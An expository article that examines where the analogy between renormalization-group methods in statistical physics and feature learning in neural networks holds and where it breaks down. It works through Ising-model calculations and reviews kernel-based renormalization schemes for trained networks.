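# Where the comparison between renormalization and feature learning in neural networks breaks down

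## What renormalization is and what is claimed about neural networks

The renormalization group (RG) is a method from physics for working out how a system of very many interacting parts behaves on large scales. It replaces the parts by fewer and coarser ones, finds out how the coarser ones interact, and then does the same again. Kenneth Wilson gave the method its modern form in the early 1970s, partly on the basis of Leo Kadanoff's idea of lumping neighbouring spins into blocks. Physicists use it above all to explain continuous phase transitions, such as the point at which a heated magnet loses its magnetism. (In spite of the name it is not a group in the mathematical sense, since a step that discards information has no inverse.)

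A deep neural network also processes its input in stages. An image goes in as a long list of pixel values, passes through a stack of layers, and comes out as a short answer such as "cat". Mehta and Schwab argued in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (2014) that for one family of networks this staged processing maps exactly onto a form of renormalization. Others have since made similar claims about deep learning in general, not all of them precise enough to check, and some are closer to a figure of speech. To tell these claims apart, we need to know what an RG step consists of and what physicists gain by repeating it.

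### One RG step, worked on a chain of spins

The usual example is the Ising model of a magnet. Each site i of a lattice has a spin Sᵢ of +1 or −1, and neighbouring spins tend to align. The probability of a configuration is proportional to exp(K Σ SᵢSⱼ), where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs. The coupling K is the strength of the interaction divided by the temperature, so K increases as the magnet cools.

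An RG step consists of three operations:

1. Coarse-grain: sum the probabilities over some of the spins, or replace each block of spins by a single one, so that fewer variables remain.
2. Rescale: measure lengths in units of the new, wider lattice spacing, so that neighbours are again one unit apart. If the variables have a magnitude, rescale that too.
3. Read off the new couplings: find the K′ with which the coarser system has a distribution of the same form as the old one.

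Efrati, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Real Space Renormalization in Statistical Mechanics*, write the whole step as K′ = R(K), where K is the full list of couplings. The third operation is the demanding one because, under the working definition in Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick's *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2017), the Hamiltonian (the energy function whose negative exponential gives the probabilities) must keep its functional form while its parameters change. Otherwise, one could not apply R to its own output. Strictly speaking, the coarser system has fewer spins and so belongs to a different space, but physicists avoid this problem by taking the lattice to be infinite.

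For a one-dimensional chain the step is short enough to do by hand. Singh and Singh (2024), in *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains*, sum over every second spin, a procedure with the name decimation. Take three neighbours S₁, S₂ and S₃ and sum over the middle one:

Σ exp(K S₁S₂ + K S₂S₃) = 2 cosh(K(S₁ + S₃)).

The result is 2 cosh 2K if the outer spins agree and 2 if they differ. An expression of the form A exp(K′S₁S₃) also takes two values and has two constants to adjust, so it fits exactly. Dividing the two cases gives e^(2K′) = cosh 2K, which is the same as

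tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

The factor A does not depend on the spins and only adds to the free energy.

If K starts at 1, successive steps reduce it to 0.663, 0.350, 0.114 and 0.013, so the effective interaction weakens. The correlation length ξ is the distance over which spins stay correlated. In the chain, the average product of two spins r sites apart is (tanh K)^r, or exp(−r/ξ) with ξ = −1/ln tanh K. At K = 1, ξ is 3.67 lattice spacings. Each step squares tanh K, which doubles its logarithm and so halves ξ, to 1.84, 0.92, 0.46 and 0.23. The surviving spins are as correlated as they were before, but two spins that started four sites apart are neighbours after two steps. ξ halves only because it is measured in lattice spacings, and the spacing doubles at each step. Without this rescaling, ξ would stay at 3.67.

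A fixed point is a set of couplings that the step leaves unchanged. Here tanh K must equal its own square, so K is either zero or infinite. At K = 0 the spins are independent, as at infinite temperature, and at K = ∞ they all point the same way, as at absolute zero. Both are trivial, because neither has any structure for a change of scale to reveal. Singh and Singh reach the same conclusion from the slope of the map, tanh 2K, which is 0 at the first fixed point and 1 at the second, whereas a phase transition needs a slope above 1. Even in a very cold chain, where K is large, each step lowers K by about 0.35 until K is small, after which it rapidly approaches zero. The one-dimensional magnet therefore has no transition at any temperature above zero.

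### Two dimensions and the critical fixed point

On a square lattice each spin has four neighbours, and summing over a spin exactly no longer gives a model of the same form. The sum produces the factor 2 cosh(K(S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₄)), which takes three different values. A single new coupling cannot match all three, so interactions appear between diagonal neighbours and among all four spins, and the next step generates more. *Interplay Between Approximation Theory and Renormalization Group* (2021) describes the common remedy of neglecting the additional terms, and warns that a single step of this kind is not enough to produce a nontrivial fixed point.

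The Migdal–Kadanoff approximation, which Singh and Singh suggest for higher dimensions, does better. Its simplest form shifts half of the bonds sideways onto their neighbours, so that the remaining bonds have strength 2K, and then decimates as in the chain. The rule becomes K′ = ½ ln cosh 4K. Decimation still weakens the interaction along each line of spins, but in two dimensions parallel lines reinforce one another. If K is small, K′ is roughly 4K² and the coupling shrinks towards zero. If K is large, K′ is roughly 2K − 0.35 and the coupling grows. The two effects balance at K* ≈ 0.305. Applying the rule three times takes a magnet that starts at K = 0.25 to 0.217, 0.168 and 0.106, and one that starts at K = 0.35 to 0.383, 0.442 and 0.552.

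That balance point is the critical fixed point, and it separates the magnets that end up disordered from those that end up ordered. A system there has an infinite correlation length and is self-similar, meaning that its statistics stay the same after every step. The approximation gives the wrong value for the critical coupling, which is exactly ½ ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.4407, but it gets the layout of the flow right.

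Whether discarding detail step by step from a critical system leads to a fixed point depends on the choice of coarse-graining. *The Renormalization-Group peculiarities of Griffiths and Pearce* points out that plain decimation, repeated forever, has no critical fixed point. At criticality, correlations fall off as a power of distance. Neighbours on the decimated lattice were further apart on the original one, so they are less correlated than neighbours were before the step, and the distribution cannot reproduce itself. Other maps avoid this problem, such as a majority rule that replaces each block of spins with a single spin of the block's majority sign.

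### Why a magnet and a fluid share exponents

Near a fixed point K*, the flow becomes linear. If the couplings are K* plus a small perturbation δ, one step turns δ into Bδ, where B is the matrix of derivatives of the new couplings with respect to the old ones. Each step multiplies a perturbation along an eigenvector of B by the eigenvalue E. If the step enlarges the unit of length by a factor b, then E = b^y, and the exponent y is the scaling dimension of the perturbation. (Efrati and colleagues tabulate d − y instead, with d the dimension of space.) A perturbation is RG-relevant if y is positive, so that it grows from step to step, and RG-irrelevant if y is negative, so that it shrinks. In the two-dimensional recursion above, the slope at K* is 1.68 and b = 2, so y ≈ 0.75 and the deviation from the critical temperature is RG-relevant.

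Measurable exponents follow from this. Let t be the relative distance from the critical temperature. One step divides the correlation length ξ by b and multiplies t by b^y, so ξ(t) = b ξ(b^y t). After n steps, when b^(ny) t has grown to 1, this gives ξ(t) = bⁿ ξ(1) = ξ(1) t^(−1/y). The correlation length therefore diverges with the exponent ν = 1/y. The crude recursion gives ν ≈ 1.34, while the exact value in two dimensions is 1. The material affects this result only through its critical temperature and a constant prefactor. Its other differences from other materials are RG-irrelevant perturbations, which have shrunk away by the time the rescaled t reaches 1.

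For three dimensions, *Easy bootstrap for the 3D Ising model* (2023) quotes ν = 0.629971(4), where the bracket gives the uncertainty in the last digit. Hence y ≈ 1.587, and the deviation from the critical temperature triples with every doubling of the length unit. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*, a 2002 review by Pelissetto and Vicari, gives y ≈ −0.84 for the RG-irrelevant perturbation that shrinks most slowly. After ten doublings, this perturbation has fallen to 0.3 per cent of its initial size, while the temperature deviation has grown about 60,000-fold. An experimenter therefore has to tune the temperature carefully but does not have to tune the microscopic details.

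In a uniaxial magnet, whose spins point one of two ways along a single axis, the magnetization vanishes as (T_c − T)^β when the temperature T rises to its critical value T_c. In a fluid boiling under pressure, the density difference between liquid and vapour vanishes by the same law at the critical point, where the two phases become indistinguishable. A crude model of the fluid, in which each lattice site is either empty (ρ = 0) or occupied (ρ = 1), becomes the Ising model when we substitute S = 2ρ − 1. The magnetic field, which corresponds to the chemical potential in the fluid, is a second RG-relevant direction. An argument like the one for ν determines β from the scaling dimensions of the two relevant directions.

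Pelissetto and Vicari collected measurements of β that include 0.324(2) and 0.327(2) for liquid–vapour transitions and 0.325(2) and 0.331(6) for uniaxial magnets. The theoretical estimate at the time was 0.3265(3). They acknowledge small discrepancies, and their list also contains a liquid–vapour value of 0.341(2), which differs from the estimate by much more than its stated error. Lev Landau's older theory, which ignores large-scale fluctuations, predicts 0.5, far from every measurement in the list.

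In physics, universality means this agreement together with its explanation. According to *A Finite Size Scaling Study of Lattice Models in the three-dimensional Ising* (2010), systems are grouped by their dimension, the range of their interaction, and the symmetry of their order parameter (the quantity, such as magnetization, that vanishes at the transition). The explanation also covers fluids, which seem not to fit because swapping liquid for vapour makes a difference, whereas reversing every spin in a magnet with no field changes nothing. Pelissetto and Vicari report that this asymmetry is RG-irrelevant and dies out faster than the leading symmetric correction. The theory also predicts that the agreement should end when the dimension changes, and in two dimensions β is 1/8.

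### Layers, labels and features

A layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of adjustable weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The output becomes the input to the next layer. A deep network has many such layers, and training it means finding good weights.

In supervised training, every example comes with a label, which is the correct answer given by a person or some other source, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the labels, and the training algorithm repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Unsupervised training uses no labels. The network learns to model the data, for instance by assigning high probability to images like those in the training set.

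Each unit in a neural network computes a scalar function of the input, which *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) calls a feature. One unit may respond to a vertical edge and another, in a later layer, to an eye. Before training, the weights are random and the features arbitrary. Feature learning is the change in these features during training. A network can train well without much feature learning. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) starts from the limit of infinitely wide networks. Under the usual scaling of the weights, these networks train in the lazy regime, where their internal features hardly change and they fit the labels by recombining the features that the random weights already supply. A comparison between renormalization and feature learning therefore needs more than the presence of layers.

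### The analogy as its proponents put it

Mehta and Schwab worked with restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs). An RBM is a probabilistic network with a layer of visible units v, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units h. It assigns an energy E(v, h) to every joint configuration, with lower energies for more probable ones. Training adjusts E, without using labels, until the network's distribution over v resembles that of the data. The hidden units' states can then serve as data for a second RBM, whose hidden states can serve as data for a third, and so on.

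On the physics side they chose a scheme of Kadanoff's, the variational RG. It couples the physical spins v to a smaller set of coarse spins h through a function T(v, h) with adjustable parameters. Summing over v leaves a Hamiltonian for h alone, and one tunes the parameters so that the free energy changes as little as possible. If H(v) is the Hamiltonian that describes the data, the proposed translation is

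T(v, h) = −E(v, h) + H(v).

Under this substitution, the weight exp(T − H) in Kadanoff's sum over v becomes exp(−E), the RBM's weight. The coarse-grained Hamiltonian of the spins and the Hamiltonian of the RBM's hidden units are then the same function. When the RBM fits the data perfectly, exp(T) is the probability of the hidden units given the visible ones. Mehta and Schwab note that the two procedures minimize different quantities when the fit is imperfect, and later authors dispute how much can be inferred from this equality about what a trained RBM preserves.

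For their first illustration, the one-dimensional chain, they drew a network by hand in which each layer carries every second spin of the layer below, so that summing out the bottom layer reproduces the tanh rule. They conceded that this network holds no information about half of the visible spins. For their second, the two-dimensional model, they trained a stack of RBMs on simulated configurations and found hidden units that coupled to compact blocks of spins. They concluded only that deep learning "may be employing a generalized RG-like scheme". They limited this conclusion to unsupervised training, because in supervised training the task determines which features matter.

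Later statements were often bolder. *Opening the black box of deep learning* (2018) calls standard renormalization "equivalent to" feature extraction in supervised learning, the case the 2014 argument had set aside. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng, 2019) describes deep learning as "a sophisticated coarse graining" and compares one layer with one RG step, though it also reports important differences. *An Enquiry on similarities between Renormalization Group and Auto-Encoders using Transfer Learning* (2021) starts from the observation that features grow more complex with depth, which is reminiscent of coarse-graining. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* calls the repeated summing-out of fine-grained features from layer to layer "representation group flow", by analogy with RG flow. Lin and colleagues translate an RG-relevant operator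 as a feature and an RG-irrelevant one as noise.

| Renormalization | Neural network | Who draws the correspondence |
|---|---|---|
| Physical spins | Visible units, holding the data | Mehta and Schwab |
| Block spins | Hidden units | Mehta and Schwab |
| Function T coupling spins to block spins | RBM energy, after adding the data's Hamiltonian | Mehta and Schwab |
| One RG step | One layer | de Mello Koch and colleagues |
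| RG flow | Change of representation with depth | *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* |
| RG-relevant operator | Feature | Lin and colleagues |
| RG-irrelevant operator | Noise | Lin and colleagues |

These correspondences differ in strength. The one for T is an equation. The one for features links two meanings of "relevant", which in physics describes growth under repeated rescaling and in machine learning usually describes usefulness for a task. Some other versions require very little of the network. *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations* (2025) bases the link on the fact that RG and networks both map one distribution to another, but shuffling the pixels of an image does this too. *Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group* (2022) claims to prove that a network trained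 on the one-dimensional chain ends with an output coupling of zero. The RG also takes the chain to zero coupling, but so would any process that removes correlations between neighbours.

### The tests for a literal claim

Peraza Coppola and colleagues describe the central gap, which is that data and models have no agreed notion of scale and no agreed method of coarse-graining. They add that earlier RG work on trained networks left out the rescaling step. The Ising calculation suggests what someone making the claim literally would have to supply.

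1. A scale and a step. Some quantity must play the part of length, some rule must remove the small-scale variables, and a rescaling must make the result comparable with what came before. On a lattice, distance does this job. For a sentence or a table of medical records there is no obvious candidate.

2. The right surviving information. An RG step preserves what governs large-scale behaviour. A trained classifier has reason to preserve task-relevant information, and the two can come apart: a network that looks for hairline cracks in photographs of metal must keep precisely the detail that block averaging erases.

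3. An account of where the coarse-graining comes from. Singh and Singh fixed their rule before choosing a value of K, whereas training fits the weights of a layer to data. Fitting alone does not disqualify a network, since Kadanoff's scheme also has parameters to tune, but then the quantity that the fit optimizes has to be one that yields an RG step.

4. One map that repeats, with a fixed point. The same R acts at every step on the chain. The layers of a network generally have different weights and often different widths, so it needs showing that they apply a common map, that this map has a fixed point, and that perturbations around it grow or shrink with definite exponents.

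5. Agreement with a known flow. On a system that physicists have already solved, the couplings must change from layer to layer as the RG equations require. For a network that decimates a chain starting at K = 1, that means 0.663 after the first layer and 0.350 after the second.

Claims of universality have to meet the same standard. In physics, universality means that systems which differ in detail have the same large-scale behaviour, including the same exponents, because they share a fixed point. Researchers who call a number or a learned feature universal because it appears in many networks have reported the agreement but have not yet found a fixed point that explains it.

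## Choosing a scale and a coarse-graining step for a network

A lattice has a built-in distance, but a network has several quantities that could serve as a scale, and each gives a different flow. Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel (2024), in *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, suggest three criteria for choosing: what the scale is, which distribution the flow starts from, and whether the flow is tractable or makes some other quantity tractable. A claim that feature learning is literally renormalization also needs a rescaling step.

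### Depth, input resolution and the amount of data

The popular version of the analogy takes depth as the scale and each layer as one step, but a layer number only counts steps. Decimation on the chain doubles the lattice spacing, so the rescaling factor b is 2. Going from layer 3 to layer 4 fixes no such factor, and without b an exponent y in b^y has no meaning. For networks with random weights, physicists can at least calculate the change from layer to layer. *Renormalization Redux*, an informal post on AI interpretability, discusses this flow through the layers alongside a flow across the space of inputs. It lists width, depth and some characteristic scale of the data as competing scales, and leaves open how they are related.

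Halverson, Maiti and Stoner used the input space. They limited the volume from which inputs come and let the couplings adjust as that volume changed. Erbin, Lahoche and Ousmane Samary (2022), in *Non-perturbative renormalization for the neural network-QFT correspondence*, replace the volume by the resolution of the data, so that very fine differences between inputs drop out first. (QFT stands for quantum field theory, whose methods they borrow.) They also propose a second flow, in which the resolution stays fixed and the standard deviation σ_W of the network's random weights changes. Their example network has one hidden layer. At infinite width, and apart from a constant due to the biases, its outputs at inputs x and y have the covariance

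σ_W² exp(−σ_W² |x − y|² / 2n),

where n is the number of input components. Distance enters only in the combination σ_W|x − y|, so doubling σ_W has the same effect on the shape of this function as measuring all input distances in units half as long. That makes σ_W a reasonable candidate for a scale.

Erbin and colleagues leave out training, so their renormalization flow cannot describe feature learning. They also doubt that the space of inputs has the properties that make distance useful in physics. Physical space looks the same in every direction, but a rotation that mixes a patient's age with her blood pressure has no obvious meaning, and we have no reason in advance to expect a network to treat the two alike. They prefer to derive an interaction's scaling from the flow itself rather than from units attached to the inputs.

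Bayesian renormalization, the approach of Berman, Klinger and Stapleton, takes the amount of data as the scale. Taking data away makes models harder to distinguish, which merges them much as coarse-graining merges microscopic configurations. Suppose that two coins land heads with probabilities 0.50 and 0.51. After 2,500 tosses, the standard error of the observed frequency is 0.01, so an observer can only just begin to tell the coins apart. After 25 tosses it is 0.1, and even probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 are hard to tell apart. Erbin and colleagues describe the RG in physics similarly, saying that coarse-graining reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how distinguishable two distributions are, until it falls below the precision of any experiment.

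According to Jefferson and colleagues, this flow starts from the target function, which the full data determine, and ends at a random network, which is all that remains without data. The part of the function that the network is least able to learn therefore survives longest, although one might expect renormalization to keep the useful part of the input. Jefferson and colleagues add that, as far as they knew in 2024, this line of work had not yet produced an analytic prediction of how well a network generalizes.

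It also lacks a rescaling step, as Peraza Coppola and colleagues point out. A scheme has to fix a unit of measurement before it can classify a difference as RG-relevant or RG-irrelevant. In the coin example, the difference in probability is 0.01 however many tosses there are, but the same difference measured in standard errors shrinks tenfold when the data shrink a hundredfold, so it scales with a definite exponent.

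### The modes of the kernel as a scale

The most developed proposal uses the network's kernel. An infinitely wide network with random weights computes a random function drawn from a Gaussian process, meaning that its values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The kernel K(x, x′) is the covariance of the values at x and x′, and it is large when the network treats the two inputs as similar. For a given distribution of inputs, the kernel decomposes into modes φ₁, φ₂, …, each a fixed function of the input, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … in decreasing order. Any function the network can compute is a sum Σ f_k φ_k(x), and λ_k is the variance of the coefficient f_k before training. Modes with larger eigenvalues correspond to longer waves in a physical system.

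Now train the network on P samples of a target function with coefficients y_k. If the ridge κ, a tolerance for mismatch between the output and the training data, is large, the average result is

f̄_k = y_k λ_k / (λ_k + κ/P).

The network reproduces the target's modes whose eigenvalues λ_k are well above κ/P and barely responds to modes with eigenvalues well below it. The amount of data thus sets a threshold in the spectrum. A renormalization flow can remove the unlearnable modes, starting with those that have the smallest eigenvalues, and stop at the threshold.

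Jefferson and colleagues carry this out for the infinitely wide network. They average over all training sets of a given expected size, and this average couples the modes to one another even though the network itself is Gaussian. Then they sum over the last few modes. If those modes have a total variance δc that is small compared with κ, the remaining modes obey the old equations with κ + δc in place of κ. Repeating the step gives

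κ_c = κ + c,

where c is the total variance removed so far. The part of the function that the network cannot learn acts as additional noise on the part that it can. Earlier calculations had arrived at a similar effective ridge without any flow, as Jefferson and colleagues acknowledge, but without a sharp criterion for which modes to absorb into it.

This simple rule assumes that the values of the removed modes, over randomly drawn inputs, are Gaussian and independent of the retained ones. Otherwise, the ridge depends on the input. Jefferson and colleagues consider a kernel with only two modes, x and x² − 1, and the target x⁵ − 10x³ + 15x. For normally distributed x, the target is orthogonal to both modes, so the standard theory predicts an average output of zero. Removing the mode x² − 1 changes how much an error at each x counts, so the network should learn a small negative slope. For the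 values they used, λ₂ = 0.1 and a ridge of 400, the predicted slope is at most 0.03 in magnitude. They averaged regressions over many random training sets of 100 points and found such a trend, which nearly disappeared when they set λ₂ to zero.

What is missing is a change of units. As it stands, κ_c = κ + c has no fixed point, since every step makes the ridge larger. Suppose, though, that the spectrum is a power law, λ_k = k^−(1+α). Removing all modes above k removes a variance of about k^−α/α, so κ_c is κ + k^−α/α. If one measures the ridge in units of k^−α, which is the order of the variance that the modes near the cutoff carry, the flow becomes

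κ_c k^α = κ k^α + 1/α.

As k falls, the first term becomes negligible and the rescaled ridge approaches 1/α, regardless of κ, provided the flow does not reach a learnable mode first. With rescaling, the same flow therefore has a fixed point, and the original ridge is an RG-irrelevant perturbation with scaling dimension −α. Jefferson and colleagues do not rescale, and they leave relevance and universality classes to future work.

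| Candidate for scale | What one step removes | Rescaling | What flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Whatever the layer discards | The layer number does not determine one | Representation of the data |
| Input resolution (Erbin and colleagues) | Fine differences between inputs | Powers of the scale, derived from the flow | Interactions in random networks |
| Amount of data (Bayesian renormalization) | Distinctions between models | None | Distribution over models |
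| Kernel modes (Jefferson and colleagues) | Unlearnable modes | None | Ridge |
| Kernel modes (Peraza Coppola and colleagues) | Unlearnable modes | Mode number and size of the output | Ratio of data to ridge; interaction strength |

### One RG step on the learned function

Peraza Coppola and colleagues remove the same modes and add the rescaling. They treat the network's output f as a field, which in physics means a quantity with a value at every point. Here the points are inputs. Training consists of gradient descent with weight decay and random noise, so the final weights are random and f is random too. The temperature of the noise is κ, which again acts as the ridge. For an infinitely wide network and large κ, the probability of f, averaged over training sets, is proportional to

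exp[ −½ Σ f_k²/λ_k − (P/2κ) Σ (f_k − y_k)² ].

The first sum describes the untrained network, and the second pulls the output towards the target. The paper assumes power laws for the kernel and the target, λ_k = k^−(1+α) and y_k² = k^−(1+β), and cites evidence that many real data sets have kernel spectra of this form.

The threshold lies where λ_k = κ/P, which gives

k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)).

One of their simulated systems has α = 0.2, κ ≈ 3.98 and P = 1,000, so k_P = 100. The formula for f̄_k gives an average output that contains 94 per cent of the target's tenth mode, 50 per cent of its hundredth and 6 per cent of its thousandth.

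Let Λ be the highest mode and r = P/κ the coupling. One step then looks like this:

1. Coarse-grain: sum over all coefficients f_k with k between Λ/ℓ and Λ. In the infinitely wide network the modes are independent, so this only produces a constant.
2. Rescale: renumber the remaining modes as k′ = ℓk, so that the highest is again Λ, and multiply f by a suitable power of ℓ.
3. Read off the new coupling: r′ = ℓ^(1+α) r.

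The factor in the third line comes from the spectrum. The mode renumbered k′ has eigenvalue ℓ^(1+α) k′^−(1+α), so restoring the original form of the first sum multiplies the second by ℓ^(1+α). With α = 0.2, removing half of the modes multiplies r by 2.30 and shifts the threshold from mode 100 to mode 200 in the new numbering.

At r = 0 the step changes nothing, so a power-law spectrum without data is self-similar along the list of modes, though not in space. The ratio of data to ridge is an RG-relevant perturbation of this fixed point, with scaling dimension 1 + α, and corresponds to the deviation from the critical temperature in a magnet. The flow ends when the cutoff reaches k_P, because no unlearnable modes are left.

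Unless β = 1 + α, the target and the random fluctuations fall off at different rates along the spectrum, and no single rescaling of f can preserve both. Peraza Coppola and colleagues preserve the target and let a factor s = ℓ^(β−α−1) multiply the Gaussian part of the exponent. In the simulations β = 0.3, so s falls as ℓ^−0.9 and the variance of the fluctuations, in rescaled units, grows as ℓ^0.9.

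### Why the interaction has a scaling interval

So far the modes do not affect one another and one could do without the RG. They interact once the width is finite or the loss contains a term in the fourth power of the error. Peraza Coppola and colleagues represent both effects by one more term in the exponent,

−PU [ Σ (f_k − y_k)² ]²,

with U as a second coupling. To get this form they assume that averages of products of four modes behave as they would for Gaussian variables, an assumption that they checked on real data.

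The standard field theory of a magnet, φ⁴ theory, has a similar term, the integral of φ(x)⁴ over space. That term is local, because it multiplies the field only by itself at the same point. It is also translation-invariant, because its strength is the same everywhere, so the wavenumbers of four interacting waves must add up to zero. The network's term has neither property. The sum in the brackets is the squared error averaged over all inputs, and squaring it couples the error at each input to the error at every other, however different the two inputs are. The term also pairs each mode with itself, and no rule requires the mode numbers to add up to zero.

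This pairing interferes with the rescaling. Successive modes are one unit apart before a step and ℓ units apart after it, so the interaction changes form slightly, acquiring a width that depends on how far the flow has gone. The effect of this width depends on what the paired modes contribute. The average error varies smoothly from one mode to the next, and its contributions scale as ℓ^(2β). The fluctuations around that average are independent from mode to mode, so only modes that coincide exactly contribute, which removes one factor of ℓ and leaves ℓ^(2β−1). A single coupling thus has more than one exponent. Peraza Coppola and colleagues call the range from 2β − 1 to 2β the scaling interval of U and use it in place of a scaling dimension. The interaction is RG-relevant if the whole interval lies above zero and RG-irrelevant if the whole interval lies below zero. More complicated interactions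 can have wider intervals. For example, the interval for the cube of a similar sum is two units wide.

For β = 0.3, the interval runs from −0.4 to 0.6. It includes zero, so by this rule U is neither RG-relevant nor RG-irrelevant. Removing nine-tenths of the modes multiplies one kind of contribution by 4 and the other by 0.4. Peraza Coppola and colleagues argue more generally that every interaction without inverse powers of k is RG-relevant, but their argument requires f to have a scaling dimension above 1, and the rescaling that preserves the target gives f a dimension of (1 + β)/2, or 0.65.

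The flow equations give a clearer answer. With m for the average error at the cutoff and v for its variance, they are

ℓ d(sr)/dℓ = β sr + 4ΛPU (m² + v/ℓ),

ℓ dU/dℓ = 2βU − 2ΛPU² (v²/ℓ + v m²).

In each equation the first term comes from rescaling and the rest from the removed modes. Whether U is relevant depends on how fast the terms with U in the first equation grow compared with sr, the coefficient they correct. When U is small, sr grows as ℓ^0.3. The term with m² grows as ℓ^0.6, faster than sr by a factor of ℓ^0.3. The term with v/ℓ has the exponent −0.4 before the growth of v is included, but v grows as ℓ^0.9 because of the factor s, so the term grows as ℓ^0.5, faster than sr by a factor of ℓ^0.2. For general α and β, these two factors have the exponents β and α, both positive. To first order, then, U behaves as an RG-relevant perturbation at these values, although its scaling interval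 alone does not show it.

### A flow without a Wilson–Fisher fixed point

In φ⁴ theory below four dimensions, rescaling strengthens the interaction while removing modes weakens it. The two effects balance at a nonzero interaction strength, the Wilson–Fisher fixed point. This is the field-theory counterpart of the critical point on the lattice, and it accounts for the critical exponents that magnets and fluids share.

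The equations for r and U have the same two effects, but they also contain terms divided by ℓ. The rule for the next step therefore depends on how many modes the earlier steps have removed. A pair of values (r, U) that is stationary at one stage will usually move at the next, so the flow has no Wilson–Fisher fixed point in the conventional sense. Peraza Coppola and colleagues find curves on which one coupling is momentarily stationary, and these curves shift as the flow proceeds. Late in the flow, the 1/ℓ terms become small and the curve for r settles. The curve for U typically lies at values of U too large for their approximation, which assumes small U. They also neglect a six-fold interaction that the flow generates.

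The comparison is literal only if the same map applies at every step. In this scheme, that holds only without interactions (U = 0), where each step is a simple multiplication. With interactions, the scheme still has coarse-graining, rescaling and couplings that flow, but the map changes from step to step.

### The Gaussian fixed point and large data sets

The one remaining fixed point, at r = 0 and U = 0, is a Gaussian process. U is RG-relevant there, so its effect grows as the flow removes modes. However, the flow stops at k_P, which rises with P, so for a given highest mode, more data shorten the flow and the interaction grows less. Two networks with different values of U may behave differently on small data sets, but both approach the Gaussian process as P increases. Peraza Coppola and colleagues call this a form of universality and compare it to asymptotic freedom, the weakening of certain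 forces between particles at very short distances.

Magnets and fluids share critical exponents because the differences between them are RG-irrelevant. The differences in the network are RG-relevant and would grow, but a large data set ends the flow before they grow much.

This fixed point is awkward for a comparison with feature learning because the infinitely wide network at U = 0 is in the lazy regime, where no features are learned. Feature learning enters the theory only through interactions such as U, which capture its leading effects. The theory therefore explains why networks agree when those effects have become unimportant.

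The argument for a Gaussian limit also depends on the width N. Peraza Coppola and colleagues work out the interaction for a network with one hidden layer and a linear activation function. For fixed output-weight variance and fixed κ, its strength is proportional to 1/N. The general theory writes this strength as U/P, so the magnitude of U is proportional to P/N. If the data set grows while the width stays fixed, the magnitude of U increases with P, and the argument no longer holds as stated. The width would have to grow in proportion to the data. Finite width also makes U negative in this example, whereas the simulations use U = 0.05, which corresponds to an added fourth-power term in the loss.

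### Loss exponents and the move from 1,000 to 500 samples

The loss per sample predicted by the flow has two parts, bias and variance. The bias comes from the gap between the average output and the target, mostly in modes beyond the threshold. Summing k^(−(1+β)) over k > k_P gives about k_P^(−β)/β, which falls with the amount of data P as P^(−β/(1+α)). The variance comes from fluctuations of the output, and the same sum with α in place of β shows that it falls as P^(−α/(1+α)). At α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the bias falls as P^(−0.25) and the variance as P^(−0.167), so halving the bias takes 16 times as much data and halving the variance takes 64 times as much.

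The interaction adds corrections to both parts. To first order in U, those to the bias fall as P^−0.5 and P^−0.417, and those to the variance as P^−0.417 and P^−0.333. Each falls faster than the term it corrects, which confirms that the system approaches the Gaussian process when U and κ stay fixed. The approach is extremely slow, though. The most persistent corrections shrink only as P^−0.167 relative to the leading terms, so making them ten times less important takes a million times as much data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues themselves expect that the deviations may be significant at any realistic P. (Whether the scaling laws that engineers measure in large models have this origin is a separate question.)

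Peraza Coppola and colleagues tested the theory by simulating the noisy training dynamics for 50 million steps. To predict the average error in a given mode, they removed all higher modes and inserted the resulting r into the Gaussian formula. The predictions agreed well with the simulation, and better than those of the plain Gaussian process or a first-order correction without the RG. The remaining deviations were largest near the threshold between learnable and unlearnable modes, where fluctuations matter most. As in the scheme of Jefferson and colleagues, the removed modes affect the others mainly by changing their effective ridge.

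A second test compares data sets of different sizes. If P falls from 1,000 to 500 while κ stays at 3.98 and U at 0.05, the threshold in the Gaussian formula drops from mode 100 to mode 56, and the simulated errors increase. Peraza Coppola and colleagues follow the flow from the larger system to ℓ = 2, undo the rescaling, and obtain new values of κ and U for the smaller system. With these values, the 500-sample system reproduces the average errors of the 1,000-sample system in each mode, once both sets of errors are divided by the square root of the sample size.

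Much of this agreement follows from the form of the equations. Ignoring the corrections from removed modes, the recipe halves κ and doubles U when P is halved. This leaves P/κ and PU unchanged, and P appears nowhere else in the exponent. The RG contributes the corrections for the 500 modes that the smaller system lacks.

In practice, reducing the tolerance does not generally make up for missing data. It works here because the theory assumes a strong ridge and ignores differences between random training sets, so it predicts the same error on training data as on new data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues call the exercise artificial and leave more practical kinds of transfer, such as adjusting the settings when a model becomes wider, to future work.

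Jefferson and colleagues do include the differences between training sets, which can alter the exponents. For a target that matches the kernel, so that β = α = 0.2, the bias part of the loss falls as P^−0.167 if the ridge is fixed. If the original ridge is zero, the unlearnable modes supply the whole effective ridge, which shrinks as more modes become learnable. The number of learnable modes then grows in proportion to P, and the loss falls as P^−0.2. The derivation is heuristic and its approximation is barely valid in this case, but it reproduces an exponent known from an earlier, more explicit solution. A theory that combines these sampling effects with rescaling would clearly improve on both schemes, and Peraza Coppola and colleagues name it as a next step.

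### Learned functions rather than layers

The flow of r and U does not refer to individual layers. The field is the output of the whole network, and the architecture enters only through the kernel's spectrum and the strength of the interaction. After training, the theorist sums over the modes to calculate how the learnable part of the function behaves. This calculation does not require an early layer to hold the fine modes or a later layer to discard them.

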